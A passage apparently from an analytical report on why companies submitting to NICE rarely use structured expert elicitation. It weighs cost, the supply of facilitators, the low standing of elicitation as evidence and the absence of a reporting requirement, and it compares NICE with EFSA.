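Cost affects the choice of method. Trial teams cited it when they replaced meetings with online forms, and the AI researchers cited it when they turned to simulated experts. It is a less convincing explanation for why companies rely on advisory boards. By the rough estimates used for the bridge, a SHELF elicitation of eight quantities would take about 157 hours and cost £9,400. Specialist doctors charge more than the £60 an hour assumed there, but even several times £9,400 is unlikely to deter a company whose sales depend on NICE's decision. Cost also doesn't explain why 19 of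 the 23 submissions with expert input gave no specific detail, because attaching the questions to a submission takes very little time.

It is harder to tell whether a shortage of facilitators is an obstacle, because nobody appears to have counted them. Only one of the 16 guidelines recommends training for anyone other than the experts, though four include sample material for facilitators. If the shortage were the main obstacle, protocols without a group discussion should spread more easily. The MRC protocol has no group discussion, but the two counts of method use in health end too early to show whether it has spread more easily.

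Soares and colleagues document some aversion to using elicitation in formal health decisions and note that it ranks low in the usual hierarchy of evidence. Oke's warning and the FDA's advice to consult the agency first suggest similar reluctance. Still, 23 of the 25 companies used expert judgement, so its low standing may discourage careful elicitation rather than the use of expert judgement itself. If a committee gives a well-run elicitation no more weight than a remark from an advisory board, the company gains nothing by paying for the elicitation. Companies may also avoid full distributions because they would reveal how unsure the experts are. Both motives are inferences.

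The lack of a requirement seems the best explanation, because it accounts for both the informal methods and the missing detail. Soares and colleagues could name only a few decision makers that advocate structured elicitation, mainly the agencies that assess treatments in Canada, the Netherlands and Britain. All five protocols call for transparent reporting, but this doesn't bind a company that follows none of them. At EFSA, by contrast, the working groups that need the answers can run the elicitation themselves. This difference is suggestive, but EFSA also differs from NICE in its questions, staff and budget, so the comparison can't show that a reporting rule alone would change what companies do.
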